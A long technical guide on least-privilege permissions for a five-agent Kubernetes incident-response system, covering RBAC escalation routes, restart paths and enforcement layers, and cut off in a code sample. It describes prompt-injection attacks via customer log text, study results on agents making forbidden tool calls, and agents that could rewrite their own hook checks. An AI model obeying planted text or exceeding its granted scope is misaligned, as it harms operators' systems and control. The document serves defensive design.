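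According to Kubernetes' good-practice guidance, anyone who can create workloads in a namespace indirectly gains access to its secrets and to the permissions of every service account there, the kind of account that each agent uses. Patching checkout's template has much the same result, because the agent can change more than the image. It can also choose which of those secrets the new pods load and which account they run as. Unless another control prevents it, an agent with permission to restart checkout could therefore obtain the permissions of the most powerful account in "shop".

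Roles can only add permissions, not deny them, so the shop can't allow patches to checkout and then forbid changes to the image. An account's permissions are the sum of every role bound to it or to a group it belongs to. If an administrator once gave a broad role to every account in "shop", the log reader keeps those permissions even after it gets a narrow role. Wildcards make this worse over time, because a rule that covers all kinds of object also covers kinds added to the cluster later.

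Kubernetes can inspect the contents of a change at a later stage, called admission. Admission policies can compare the old object with the new one and refuse a patch that touches the image. Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), the proposal that introduced these policies, lists them as stable since version 1.30. Käldström considers the combination awkward because the administrator has to grant too much in the role and then remember to restrict it in the policy, which has to be active before the role is. An account that can write admission policies could also block every change to the cluster, by mistake or on purpose.

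Käldström proposes attaching the condition to the permission itself. In one example, a caller can update an object only if a sensitive field stays the same, which is the limit a restart needs. A first trial version was planned for Kubernetes 1.37, which came out on 26 August (Kubernetes, 2026). Trial features can change or disappear, so for now the shop needs a role and an admission policy together, or a typed action in front of them that offers only the restart.

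Kubernetes protects its access rules better. A caller can't create a role with permissions it lacks, so an agent that can edit roles can't normally give itself more permissions. But some permissions get around this protection. The verb "escalate" removes the restriction on creating roles, "bind" lets a caller assign a role whose permissions it doesn't have, and "impersonate" lets it act as someone else. Permission to issue tokens for other service accounts has a similar effect. The inventory should class all four as changes to permissions, and none of the shop's five agents needs any of them.

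### Every route to a restart

Refusing the log reader permission to patch checkout doesn't guarantee that it can't restart checkout, because there are at least six routes to a restart:

- Patching the deployment is the standard route. Kubernetes replaces the pods gradually and by default keeps at least three quarters of them running.
- Deleting the pods makes the ReplicaSet start new ones. If the caller deletes them all at once, checkout is down until the replacements are ready.
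- Running a command inside a container can kill the main process, and Kubernetes then starts the container again.
- Scaling the deployment to zero and back up replaces every pod, with an outage in between.
- Editing configuration can start a restart if the cluster runs an add-on that watches for changes. Stackable documents one that restarts certain workloads when a configuration object or secret they use changes.
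- Pushing to a code repository restarts checkout if a deployment tool keeps the cluster matched to that repository, an arrangement called GitOps. Kubernetes sees a request from the deployment tool's account and has no record of the agent.

The configuration route is easy to overlook because permission to edit a configuration object isn't labeled as permission to restart anything. Whether an edit causes a restart depends on the cluster's add-ons. Stakater's *Annotation Reference* describes a similar tool, Reloader, which for one type of workload either patches the pod template or deletes the pods, depending on a setting. Whoever lists the shop's operations therefore has to know what is installed in the cluster as well as what the roles allow.

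The shop can limit a patch permission to the checkout deployment, but the agent can still change anything about that deployment, including which program it runs. Permission to delete pods doesn't let the agent change the program, but it is hard to limit to checkout. Kubernetes generates a new name for each of a deployment's pods, so a rule that lists the current pods won't cover their replacements. If other services share the namespace, the agent can delete their pods too. Putting checkout in its own namespace removes most of that problem.

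Deleting pods also bypasses any disruption budget a team has set, which limits how many of a service's pods may be down at once. Kubernetes applies the budget when a caller evicts a pod (asks for its orderly removal) but not when a caller deletes it. Argo Rollouts, an alternative to the standard deployment, therefore restarts pods by evicting them. According to Argo Rollouts' *Restarting Rollout Pods*, these restarts stay within disruption budgets and remove only a limited number of pods at a time.

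GitOps can also undo a fix. Stakater warns that deployment tools may treat a patched template as drift, a difference between the cluster and the repository. If the remediation agent rolls checkout back in the cluster while the repository still lists the leaking release, a tool set to correct drift will bring the leak back. A lasting rollback then has to go through the repository, so the remediation agent needs a way to propose or make a commit there.

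Repository access is often much too broad. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that uses an older type of GitHub token with general repository access. The assistant can call about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. If the shop's change-history reader used such a token to look up releases, it could deploy a new version of checkout by committing to the right file. The reader only needs to read one repository, and GitHub offers tokens with that limit. For the remediation agent, a GitHub App can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

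### Why read access is not harmless

Three of the five agents only read. Some read access would still let them act, and some could leak data or slow the recovery, so giving them read access to everything would be convenient but risky.

Reading secrets in Kubernetes can effectively expand the caller's permissions, because a namespace's secrets can include credentials that let the caller act as any of its service accounts. The built-in "view" role excludes secrets for this reason. A sub-agent's role can start from "view" or from an explicit list of object kinds, without granting get, list or watch on secrets. The "edit" role is unsuitable because it allows access to secrets and lets the caller run pods as any service account in the namespace.

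Some incidents involve a secret, such as an expired certificate or a password that someone changed in only one place. An agent investigating such an incident needs to know when the secret last changed or when it expires, but almost never needs its value. The shop can provide a small tool that reads the secret and returns only the dates.

Credentials also turn up outside secret objects. A developer may type a password directly into checkout's settings, where anyone who can list pods or read the deployment can see it. Anyone who can read the deployment history may still find it in an old ReplicaSet after the developer removes it from the current one. The shop should move such values into secret objects and replace the old passwords, because moving them doesn't remove them from the history.

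Personal data in logs needs a different remedy, since the log reader can't do its job without logs. Checkout should remove names, addresses and card details before it writes a log line, or the logging system should remove them before storing it. Text written by customers will still get through sometimes. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attack needed untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, all in one agent. The log reader has to have the first two, so the shop should block it from posting messages, opening web pages or writing to public places. Withdrawing its access to the logs halfway through an incident wouldn't be enough, because anything it has already read stays in its context.

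#### A read permission that runs commands

Every machine in a Kubernetes cluster runs a program called the kubelet, which starts the pods on that machine. The kubelet has its own API for reading metrics and logs and for running commands inside containers. For years, one permission called nodes/proxy covered almost all of this API, so administrators granted it to monitoring tools that only needed metrics.

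Many of them granted only "get" on nodes/proxy, which looks read-only. Early in 2026, security researchers showed that this permission was enough to run commands in any pod on the machines it could reach. A connection for running commands opens with a request that looks like a read, and the kubelet checked only that opening request. Kubernetes' good-practice guidance now says that "get" on nodes/proxy is not a read-only permission. It adds that these calls bypass audit logging and admission control, so the usual records wouldn't show them and the admission policy that protects checkout's image wouldn't stop them.

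Kubernetes (2026) announced the fix in April, with version 1.36. Metrics, machine statistics, health checks and several other functions now have their own permissions, and a monitoring tool that holds only those for metrics and statistics can't run commands. Upgrading doesn't remove the danger, because the kubelet still accepts the old permission, nodes/proxy, to avoid breaking existing tools. According to the announcement, dozens of widely used installation packages grant it by default. An administrator has to search the cluster's roles for nodes/proxy and replace it.

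For the shop, the metrics reader should have no permissions on machines and should query the monitoring system instead. The monitoring system's own account needs the same search, because if that account holds nodes/proxy, anyone who takes over the monitoring system can run commands in checkout's pods, whatever the agents' roles allow.

Other sources of evidence also accept commands. Many clusters have a service mesh, a layer of small proxies that carry traffic between services. Zhao and colleagues note that the interfaces that show routes and retry settings can also change how much traffic each version receives and how long callers wait. An agent with a general credential for the mesh could send all customers to the leaking release without touching a deployment. If the mesh can issue a read-only credential, the agents that only read should use it. If it can't, the shop needs a gateway in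 front of the mesh that passes on only read requests.

#### Expensive questions during an outage

Queries use resources too, and resources are short during an incident. Searching every service's logs for the past month, or running a metrics query that covers every pod, can slow the system that the on-call engineers are using to find the fault. The shop's three readers also work in parallel, and each may try several versions of a query before it gets a useful answer.

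Jarmak describes how unrestricted retries amplify load when capacity has already fallen, and recommends limiting admitted work, adding random delays between attempts and reserving some capacity for recovery. The analysis concerns coding agents, but the same problem arises when a metrics reader repeats a timed-out query, or when checkout's callers retry their requests in the leaking-cache incident.

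A Kubernetes role can't limit the load a read creates, since it allows or refuses the read whatever its size. Those limits should be set in the search tool and in the logging and metrics systems: a maximum time range, a cap on the number of results, a timeout, and a cap on how many queries each agent can run at once. The tool should also mark results it has cut short, or the log reader may report that checkout had no errors after seeing only part of the period. The agents should search stored copies of logs and metrics wherever the shop has them, and avoid sending heavy queries to checkout's own database while it is under strain.

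## Assigning operations to each specialist agent

Twelve operations and five agents make 60 combinations, and the shop has to allow or refuse each one. If all five agents share an administrator's account, the production systems allow all 60. Trimming the shared account helps less than one might expect. Between them the agents need eight of the twelve operations, so an account with only those eight still allows 40 combinations, and the log reader can still restart checkout. With a separate account for each agent, nine are enough:

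| Operation | Coordinator | Log reader | Metrics reader | Change-history reader | Remediation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| List pods | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Query metrics | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Read deployment history | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Read configuration | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Read secrets | – | – | – | – | – |
| Run a command in a container | – | – | – | – | – |
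| Restart | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Scale | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Roll back | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Delete a pod | – | – | – | – | – |
| Change access rules | – | – | – | – | – |

### Why these nine

The log reader has to list pods because Kubernetes keeps logs by pod and generates the pods' names. The listing also includes each pod's status, which records why its container last stopped. This is useful evidence when a program runs out of memory, because it often dies before it can log the fact.

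The metrics reader needs access only to the monitoring system, which already labels its measurements with pod names. The change-history reader needs configuration as well as release history, since a changed setting can break checkout without a new release. Agents with broader access read much the same information. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents could run any Kubernetes command on test clusters with simulated failures, and between 60% and 72% of their tool calls were read-only Kubernetes commands, mostly on pods, deployments and configuration objects.

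The remediation agent can restart, scale and roll back checkout, and can list pods to see whether new ones have started. Scaling spreads the load across extra copies while a rollback runs. For security, the agent can't read logs, which can contain text written by customers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a test that Meta calls the "Agents Rule of Two". It covers the same combination as the attack on private GitHub repositories, but counts privileged actions alongside private data, and changes to a system alongside sending data out. The remediation agent can take privileged actions and change a system, so it gets no text directly from customers. A planted instruction could still reach it through the coordinator's request.

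The coordinator gets no permissions. It reads every agent's findings, including those drawn from customers' text, so a planted instruction that gets past the log reader reaches the coordinator next. Because it has no permissions, the coordinator can only ask other agents to act, though those requests still give it some power.

No agent gets permission to read secrets, run commands in a container, delete pods, or change access rules. Either of the first two would give an agent checkout's own access, deleting pods achieves little that a restart doesn't, and no incident requires an agent to change access rules.

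Because of these refusals, the shop's agents can't start temporary containers to test the network from inside the cluster, so an engineer may have to investigate a suspected network fault. In SREGym, about a fifth of the changes made by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started containers for this purpose.

### The log reader's account and role

Kubernetes needs three objects before it can enforce the log reader's column: an account, a role and a binding that connects them. The account comes first:

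```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  name: log-reader
  namespace: agents
automountServiceAccountToken: false
```

The first two lines specify the type of Kubernetes object. The name is the identity that will appear in Kubernetes' records. The account sits in a separate namespace, "agents", so that a new pod in "shop" can't run under an agent's account. Podala Narasimha uses the same arrangement so that a single policy can match every agent by the first part of its account name.

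By default, Kubernetes puts a token for the account into every pod that runs under it. The last line turns this off. The pod that runs the log-search tool instead requests a short-lived token and mounts it only in that tool's container, so the token isn't on disk in the pod's other containers.

The role lists what the account may do:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
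  name: read-pod-logs
  namespace: shop
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

A Role applies to one namespace, here "shop", whereas a ClusterRole can apply to all of them. Kubernetes sorts object types into API groups, and the empty quotation marks stand for the original group, which includes pods. The first rule lets the log reader list pods and fetch one by name. The standard log command fetches a pod before its logs to find out which containers the pod has. The second rule lets the log reader read the logs.

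The omissions matter as much. There is no wildcard, no write verb and no mention of deployments, secrets or command execution.

The binding puts the role into effect:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: log-reader-in-shop
  namespace: shop
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: log-reader
  namespace: agents
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
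  kind: Role
  name: read-pod-logs
```

"Subjects" names the account that receives the permissions, and "roleRef" names the role. The binding is in the "shop" namespace, so the permissions apply only there. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone edit the roleRef of an existing binding, so an administrator has to create a new binding to give the log reader a different role. A new binding is easier to notice in a review than a changed line.

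If the shop keeps its logs in Amazon's CloudWatch Logs instead, the equivalent is a policy that allows only the "logs:FilterLogEvents" action on the log group that holds checkout's logs. The shop attaches this policy to a cloud role that only the log reader can use.

### Targets, arguments, data and time

The role has gaps. It covers every pod in "shop", including those of other services, and it can't limit how many hours of logs a search returns or remove a customer's address from them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, define least privilege for agents at five levels:

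- The tool inventory determines which tools the agent can see.
- The invocation level asks whether the current step needs the chosen tool.
- The argument level restricts the object, query, recipient or amount in the call.
- The data level restricts how much of the result reaches the model, and removes sensitive fields.
- The delegation level prevents a sub-agent from receiving more authority than its subtask needs.

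The table of 60 combinations settles the tool inventory, and the accounts make it binding. Surapani and colleagues warn that a system that restricts only the inventory leaves each remaining tool with broad power. A rollback tool that accepts any version is an example. The shop therefore needs limits on each of the nine permissions. The numbers here are examples:

| Agent and operation | Target | Arguments | What the model gets back |
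|---|---|---|---|
| Log reader: read logs | Checkout's pods | One hour and 500 lines per search | Matching lines, without customers' details |
| Log reader: list pods | Checkout's pods | None | Names, status and last reason for stopping |
| Metrics reader: query metrics | Checkout and the services it depends on | One day per query | Measurements and pod names |
| Change-history reader: read history | The checkout deployment | Last ten versions | Versions, times and differences, without passwords |
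| Change-history reader: read configuration | Checkout's own configuration objects | Objects on a fixed list | Settings, without passwords |
| Remediation agent: list pods | Checkout's pods | None | Names and whether each pod is ready |
| Remediation agent: restart | The checkout deployment | None | Success or failure |
| Remediation agent: scale | The checkout deployment | Between 3 and 12 copies | Old and new number of copies |
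| Remediation agent: roll back | The checkout deployment | A version on an approved list | The version now running |

A Kubernetes role can enforce some of the limits on targets but none of the limits on arguments. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a role that allows scaling and therefore also allows scaling to zero, and supplies an admission policy that rejects any request from an agent's account to scale to zero. The paper reports no measurements of how well its controls work, but this policy is an ordinary Kubernetes check that doesn't depend on a model. The tool has to enforce limits on returned data by removing sensitive fields before the model reads the result.

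The invocation level is the hardest to enforce with fixed rules. The shop could refuse a rollback until the change-history reader has reported a recent release, but the program that checks this has to keep track of the incident. Without such a check, the model decides whether a step is necessary.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a token with an expiry time can remain valid after the task is finished, or expire in the middle of it. They recommend tracking the state of the task and the number of calls as well as the time. For the shop, closing the incident should end all nine permissions, even if the tokens have not expired. A limit on the number of restarts per incident would also stop an agent that keeps restarting checkout without fixing the leak.

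Limits on single calls also don't control what an agent can infer by combining results. Surapani and colleagues call this problem aggregation inference and find no settled solution. In the shop, the risk lies mainly with the coordinator, which holds no permissions but reads all the findings. Keeping personal data out of the logs also leaves the coordinator less to combine.

### AOI and the value of separating reading from writing

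*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) claims that separating read access from write access not only improves security but also makes agents better at resolving incidents. Its system has four agents and three stores of information, one each for the raw output of commands, the list of tasks and hypotheses, and a compressed summary of the evidence.

| Agent | Job | Access to production | Raw output | Tasks and hypotheses | Compressed evidence |
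|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Plans and chooses the next step | None | – | Read and write | Read |
| Probe | Investigates | Read-only commands | Write | Read | – |
| Executor | Makes changes | Write commands on an approved list | Write | Read | – |
| Compressor | Shortens the evidence | None | Read | – | Write |

AOI works in rounds. The Observer reads the compressed evidence from the previous round and summaries of earlier rounds, then decides whether to investigate, make a change or submit an answer. The Probe or the Executor then runs the commands. The Compressor removes repeated lines and uses a model to condense the rest for the next round. The Observer corresponds to the shop's coordinator and the Executor to its remediation agent, while the Probe does the work of all three readers.

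Yang and colleagues tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 86 tasks on live Kubernetes clusters. The tasks cover detecting a fault, locating it, finding its cause and repairing it. Their main comparison is with STRATUS, the earlier multi-agent system. Both systems used the same untrained models:

| Model and measure | STRATUS, all 86 tasks | AOI, all 86 tasks | STRATUS, 13 repair tasks | AOI, 13 repair tasks |
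|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, best of five runs | 41.9% | 66.3% | 15.4% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | 22.1% | 38.6% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one run | 43.0% | 58.1% | 23.1% | 53.8% |

AOI solved 66.3% of tasks and STRATUS 41.9%, counting a task as solved if any of five independent runs solved it. A shop with one failing checkout service can't rely on having five attempts. The average across runs is closer to what one attempt would achieve, and AOI still does much better overall on that measure. The average gap is smaller for repairs, where AOI solved three tasks out of 13 and STRATUS solved two. With GPT-4o-mini, AOI repaired seven and STRATUS three.

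It is unclear why AOI performed better. Yang and colleagues write that "The gains stem from read-write separation", but *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) already restricts its detection and diagnosis agents to read-only commands and confines them in sandboxes. AOI goes further by separating the agent that plans a repair from the one that carries it out, but it also adds the Compressor, two kinds of memory, up to five rounds of investigation per step, and automatic retries. Yang and colleagues credit the memory for part of the gain in finding causes.

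An ablation, which removes one component and measures the effect, could show what the separation contributes if it let the Probe make changes and kept everything else the same. The ablation in *AOI* keeps the separation in all four versions and tests two other components. One is extra training for the Observer, which raised average success from 33.7% to 42.9% on 63 tasks outside its training set. The other is the Evolver, which rewrites failed investigations into corrected plans for the Observer to follow.

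Chen and colleagues did test STRATUS without the feature they thought mattered, which was undoing a failed change before retrying. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair tasks, compared with two when it had only one attempt and three when it could retry without undoing the failed change. The sample is small, but the results are better evidence for undoing failed changes than anything in *AOI* is for separating reads from writes. *AOI* does show that an agent system can perform well when only one of its agents can change production. That is enough for the shop, which already has a security reason to separate reads from writes.

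AOI's permissions are also broader than the shop's. The Executor's approved list has 47 command patterns. In one published example, databases can't start because someone deleted the definition of a storage type. The Executor recreates the definition, then follows the Observer's instructions to delete the stuck storage requests and restart every deployment in the namespace. All twelve pods recover. Of these steps, the shop's remediation agent could only restart checkout, so an engineer would have to handle the incident. The Observer is a model and decides when there is enough evidence to call the Executor, so the approved list is a firmer limit than the Observer's judgment.

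### When to split agents and when to merge them

Performance gives little reason to split agents as finely as possible. Clark and colleagues compared STRATUS with Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's fixed roles, on 90 problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of the failures, against 54.8% for STRATUS, though it used 1.81 times as many tokens. With unrelated disturbances added to the clusters, the gap widened to 53.7% against 39.6%. The two systems differ in more than their number of agents, so the result doesn't show that splitting hurts. Production reports don't settle whether splitting helps or hurts either, because every one that the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found came from the operator that built the agent.

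Permissions are a better guide to which agents to merge. The shop should keep two agents separate if merging them would create one that can change production and also reads text that outsiders can write. That rules out merging the log reader with the remediation agent. Merging the log reader with the metrics reader is less dangerous, since neither can change anything, but the coordinator would lose the metrics as an independent check on the logs.

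The metrics reader and the change-history reader are the best candidates for merging. Neither normally reads customers' text, and the merged agent would need the same three permissions. The shop would lose some speed because the two could no longer work in parallel.

Splitting the remediation agent into a restart agent and a rollback agent would achieve little in Kubernetes, because both would need permission to patch the checkout deployment, so each could do the other's job. They could also interfere with each other, for example if one restarted checkout while the other was rolling it back. STRATUS avoids such conflicts with a lock that lets only one agent make changes at a time.

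A team that finds individual scopes too much work can use a few standard levels. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) assigns each agent to one of several permission tiers, each with a strict list of tools, and rejects misconfigured agents at installation. If the shop gave its three readers one tier with all five ordinary read operations, it would allow 19 combinations instead of nine. The three that change production would still belong to the remediation agent alone. The main loss would be confidentiality, since every reader could see customers' text and checkout's configuration. Broad tiers are riskier for agents that make changes. The paper's deployment tier includes a shell, and some dangerous uses of it are forbidden only in the agent's instructions, which a model may not follow.

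#### What hand-offs cost

Dividing operations more finely among agents requires more messages between them, and each message can lose detail. It also slows repairs, because agents often find the right fix by trying one and observing the result. In Clark and colleagues' tests without added disturbances, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 61.5% of the failures that it had first diagnosed wrongly. It needed 3.82 attempts on average in those cases, compared with 1.88 when the diagnosis was right.

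In the shop, the remediation agent can see whether new pods have started but not whether customers' requests are faster. After each attempt, it reports to the coordinator, which asks the metrics reader to check. If this takes too long, the shop could give the remediation agent a tenth permission, to query metrics. The risk is small as long as checkout doesn't put text from customers into its metric labels.

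Too little access can also leave an agent guessing. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* cites 900 experiments on a mobile-network system running on Kubernetes, in which access to tools raised the agents' average success at repairs from 10.9% to 61.1%. The results show how much agents depend on seeing the live system, but because the comparison is with agents that had no tools, they don't show how much a narrow set of tools would reduce success.

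A refused request shouldn't leave an agent stuck or send it looking for another way in, as happened with PocketOS's token. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a recovery system in which one agent diagnoses, another plans and a third checks the plan. A small trusted program validates each proposed change before anything runs. When it rejects a proposal, it reports which rule was broken, and the planner gets up to three attempts. The shop's tools could return similar explanations to the log reader, such as that restarts are the remediation agent's job or that only an engineer can read a secret.

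### How AWS and OpenAI divide the work

AWS's tutorial splits the work by data source, much as the shop does. A supervisor directs four specialists, for Kubernetes, logs, metrics and runbooks, and the gateway offers five tools for each. But the software that runs all five agents uses one access token for the gateway. The gateway can't distinguish between the specialists, so dividing the work among them doesn't limit what each one can reach. For example, the gateway would have to accept a request for logs from the metrics agent.

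This matters less because the tools are meant to be read-only. The supervisor gives people the fix as text. In the worked example, the fix includes deleting a pod and running a command inside the database's container, two operations that the shop denies to every agent.

OpenAI's *Build an SRE agent for incident response*, a guide that also uses a failing checkout service, barely divides the work at all. It creates one session, in which the model can start up to three sub-agents at once, and defines one list of tools. A single function returns metrics, logs and deployments together, so there are no separate readers. The limits are on the credentials and the tools:

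- The GitHub token covers one repository and can only read its contents and pull requests.
- The list of GitHub tools has five entries, all for reading.
- The credentials for GitHub, AWS and the chat service stay outside the sandbox where the agent runs commands.
- The rollback tool only makes a proposal, which waits until a person approves or rejects it in the chat.

Even after approval the example changes nothing. It records the decision and tells the agent that no rollback has run.

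Like the shop, OpenAI distinguishes between directing an agent and restricting it. A setting tells the agent which repository to look at, and the token's permissions restrict its access. The tools on the shared list can't change production, so sharing them is a greater risk to confidentiality than to the running service. If a team added a rollback tool to that list, the agent that reads customers' text in the logs could also use it to change production. The team would therefore need a separate remediation agent with its own credential.

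## Enforcing the limits outside the model

Under the shop's table of permissions, the log reader may not restart checkout. That decision has no effect until something refuses the call. Suppose a customer plants a log line that describes a known fault and gives a restart as the documented fix, and the model behind the log reader tries to restart checkout. The shop can stop the restart at five places between the model and Kubernetes:

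| Place | What stops the restart | What gets past | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction only to read logs | Planted text that persuades the model, or the model's own error | Anyone who edits the agent's instructions |
| Tool list | The model has no restart tool | Another tool that can cause a restart, such as a shell | Anyone who configures the agent |
| Check in the agent's own software | Code that inspects each call before it runs | Calls by a route the code doesn't cover | Anyone who configures the agent, and the agent itself if it can write to the right files |
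| Gateway | A separate program with no rule allowing this agent to restart anything | Calls that don't go through the gateway | Whoever maintains the gateway's rules |
| Credential at the API | Kubernetes, because the log reader's role doesn't allow it | A request that carries a stronger credential | Cluster administrators |

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems, where a component called a reference monitor decides whether to allow each access. Programs must be unable to bypass or alter the monitor, and people must be able to verify that it works. According to the paper, rules written in a prompt meet none of these conditions. The other four places to enforce limits do better or worse depending mainly on whether the agent can reach or avoid the check.

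### The prompt

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the log reader's instructions, such as "Only read logs and never restart anything." This often works, and a similar instruction worked for most models in LogJack.

Models differ widely in how often they attempt forbidden calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a test of 27 models in which planted text presented a forbidden call as a necessary step in the user's task. Cheaper models attempted the call about 60% of the time on average and flagship models about 19%, though some models in both groups had high rates. A team might well choose a cheap model to read large volumes of logs.

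A limit stated only in the prompt can also be lost. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, cites a test in which an agent never acted outside its scope until the researchers removed the one sentence that stated the scope. After that, it did so 17.1% of the time. Such a sentence can also disappear by accident, because agent software often shortens long conversations by summarising them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. An instruction that a coordinator gives at the start of a long investigation, such as "Don't change anything yet", could be lost this way.

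Yan also measured how many written security rules existing controls can enforce. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. A program and a language model picked out 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Claude Code's built-in settings could enforce only about 4% to 16% of these rules, depending on how closely a setting had to match the rule. Two security practitioners checked a sample of the labels.

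The study's files came from the top of a GitHub search, and its method missed about a third of the eligible rules. It also didn't count controls that need extra code, so many of the remaining rules may still be enforceable. The more useful finding for the shop is that a developer gets no sign of which rules are enforced. "Do not run rails credentials" and "Never commit secrets or tokens" are both ordinary sentences in the same file, but only the first can become a setting that blocks the command, because no built-in control reads the contents of a commit. "Never restart checkout" can be enforced too, but someone has to set up the control.

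### The list of tools

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared an instruction with a shorter tool list. The benchmark has 200 tasks that tempt an agent from one part of a company to use another part's tools. In one, an analytics agent hears from a supposed chief financial officer who wants it to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The model sees between 71 and 182 tools and has to call one. Uppala tested three conditions:

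- With no guidance, the model saw every tool.
- With a prompt, it saw every tool along with a list of the ones it could use and an order not to use the rest.
- With a gateway, it saw only the tools for its own role.

The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Prompt | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
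| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt helped Llama a great deal and Qwen very little, and an operator couldn't have predicted this difference from the models' general ability. False claims of authority worked especially well on Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeding 96% of the time without guidance and 22% with the prompt.

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The gateway checks the agent's role again when a call arrives, in case the model names a tool it never saw. The checks on a tool listing took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine.

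The other percentages are probably higher than they would be in a real system, because the models had to call a tool. In a further test, the models could decline. For 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call 99% of the time with the prompt alone, but Llama declined only 13% of the time. Uppala tested three models, two of them small, and only one prompt template, so a different prompt might work better.

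Compared with the prompt alone, filtering raised Llama's success rate on legitimate tasks from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The gateway never refused a permitted call, so the differences came from how the models chose among fewer tools.

Uppala states two further limits that matter to the shop. The gateway trusts the service that issues the agents' tokens and the registry that describes the tools. It also offers no protection when an agent passes work to another agent with broader permissions. The shop's coordinator does this whenever it asks the remediation agent for a rollback.

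#### What sub-agents inherit

A short tool list protects the shop only if the developer gives one to the log reader. The list is optional when defining a sub-agent in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software as Claude Code. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that a sub-agent without a list inherits every tool available to sub-agents, so the log reader could get the rollback tool. If the developer supplies a list, tools not on it are absent from the sub-agent's session, and the model works without them.

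Other defaults also favour broad access:

- The main agent can start a built-in general-purpose sub-agent even if the developer defined none. A setting turns this off.
- Sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own unless the developer limits the depth.
- A sub-agent inherits some permission modes from the main session, including the one that approves file edits automatically. A stricter mode in the sub-agent's own definition doesn't override them.

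Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) and also found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions.

According to Anthropic, the SDK's "allowed_tools" option approves the named tools in advance but doesn't remove any others. The model can still call an unlisted tool, and the permission mode then largely decides what happens to the call.

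### Checks in the agent's own software

The software around a model can run code that inspects each tool call before the tool runs. Lehrburger and He (2026) use such checks in *The site reliability agent*, an Anthropic tutorial that builds an incident-response agent able to change the system it investigates. The tutorial runs on the reader's computer, with a database, an API server, a traffic generator and the Prometheus monitoring system in local Docker containers. Some of the evidence, such as the alert history, is simulated. Nothing in the tutorial touches a production service, but Lehrburger and He explain how to connect the agent to real systems, so readers may copy its permissions too.

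Lehrburger and He stage a configuration error by cutting the API server's pool of database connections from 20 to 1, and requests begin to fail. The agent has 12 tools, including one that edits configuration files and one that runs shell commands. The first prompt asks it to find the cause and "do NOT apply any fixes yet". A second prompt asks it to restore the setting, redeploy the server and write a report. The pause between the prompts lets a person review the diagnosis before asking for the fix.

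The agent followed the instruction. It made 11 tool calls during the investigation, all of them reads, found the bad setting and reported that it was waiting for approval. Lehrburger and He describe this step as using "read-only tools", which is accurate for that run. But both steps use the same options object, which approves all 12 tools in advance. During the investigation, only the sentence in the prompt kept the agent from editing files or redeploying the server, so it could have done either if a misleading log line had led it to ignore that sentence.

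#### What the checks cover

Several of the tutorial's limits are good. The configuration tools resolve a file's full path before comparing it with the permitted folder, so they reject any path that leads outside it. The log tool accepts only four container names. A hook, a script that the agent software runs before a tool call, rejects any edit that sets the connection pool size outside 5 to 100. That rule would have blocked the change that caused the incident. A second hook checks the same value before a redeployment.

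The shell tool is much looser. It checks only that the command begins with "docker" or "docker-compose". It then starts that program directly instead of passing the line to a shell, which prevents someone from adding an unrelated command at the end. Restricting the agent to Docker commands is a much weaker limit than it sounds, because Docker can start new containers, run commands inside existing ones, delete containers and their stored data, and usually give a container access to files on the host machine.

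The folder limit has a similar gap. The permitted folder also holds the file that defines which services run. The first hook checks only the connection pool, so an edit to that file could change what the next redeployment starts.

The tutorial also leaves the software's built-in tools in place and uses the "acceptEdits" mode, which automatically approves those tools' file edits inside the working folder, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Those edits don't go through the tutorial's own editing tool, so its folder limit and pool-size hook don't apply to them. The hook scripts are in the same folder, so the agent could rewrite these checks unless the software protects that location separately.

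#### An investigation that cannot write

A safer version gives the investigation its own options and its own tool server:

```python
READ_TOOLS = [
    "query_metrics", "list_metrics", "get_service_health",
    "get_alerts", "get_logs", "get_container_logs",
    "get_recent_deployments", "read_config_file",
]

investigate = ClaudeAgentOptions(
    system_prompt=SYSTEM_PROMPT,
    mcp_servers={"read": {
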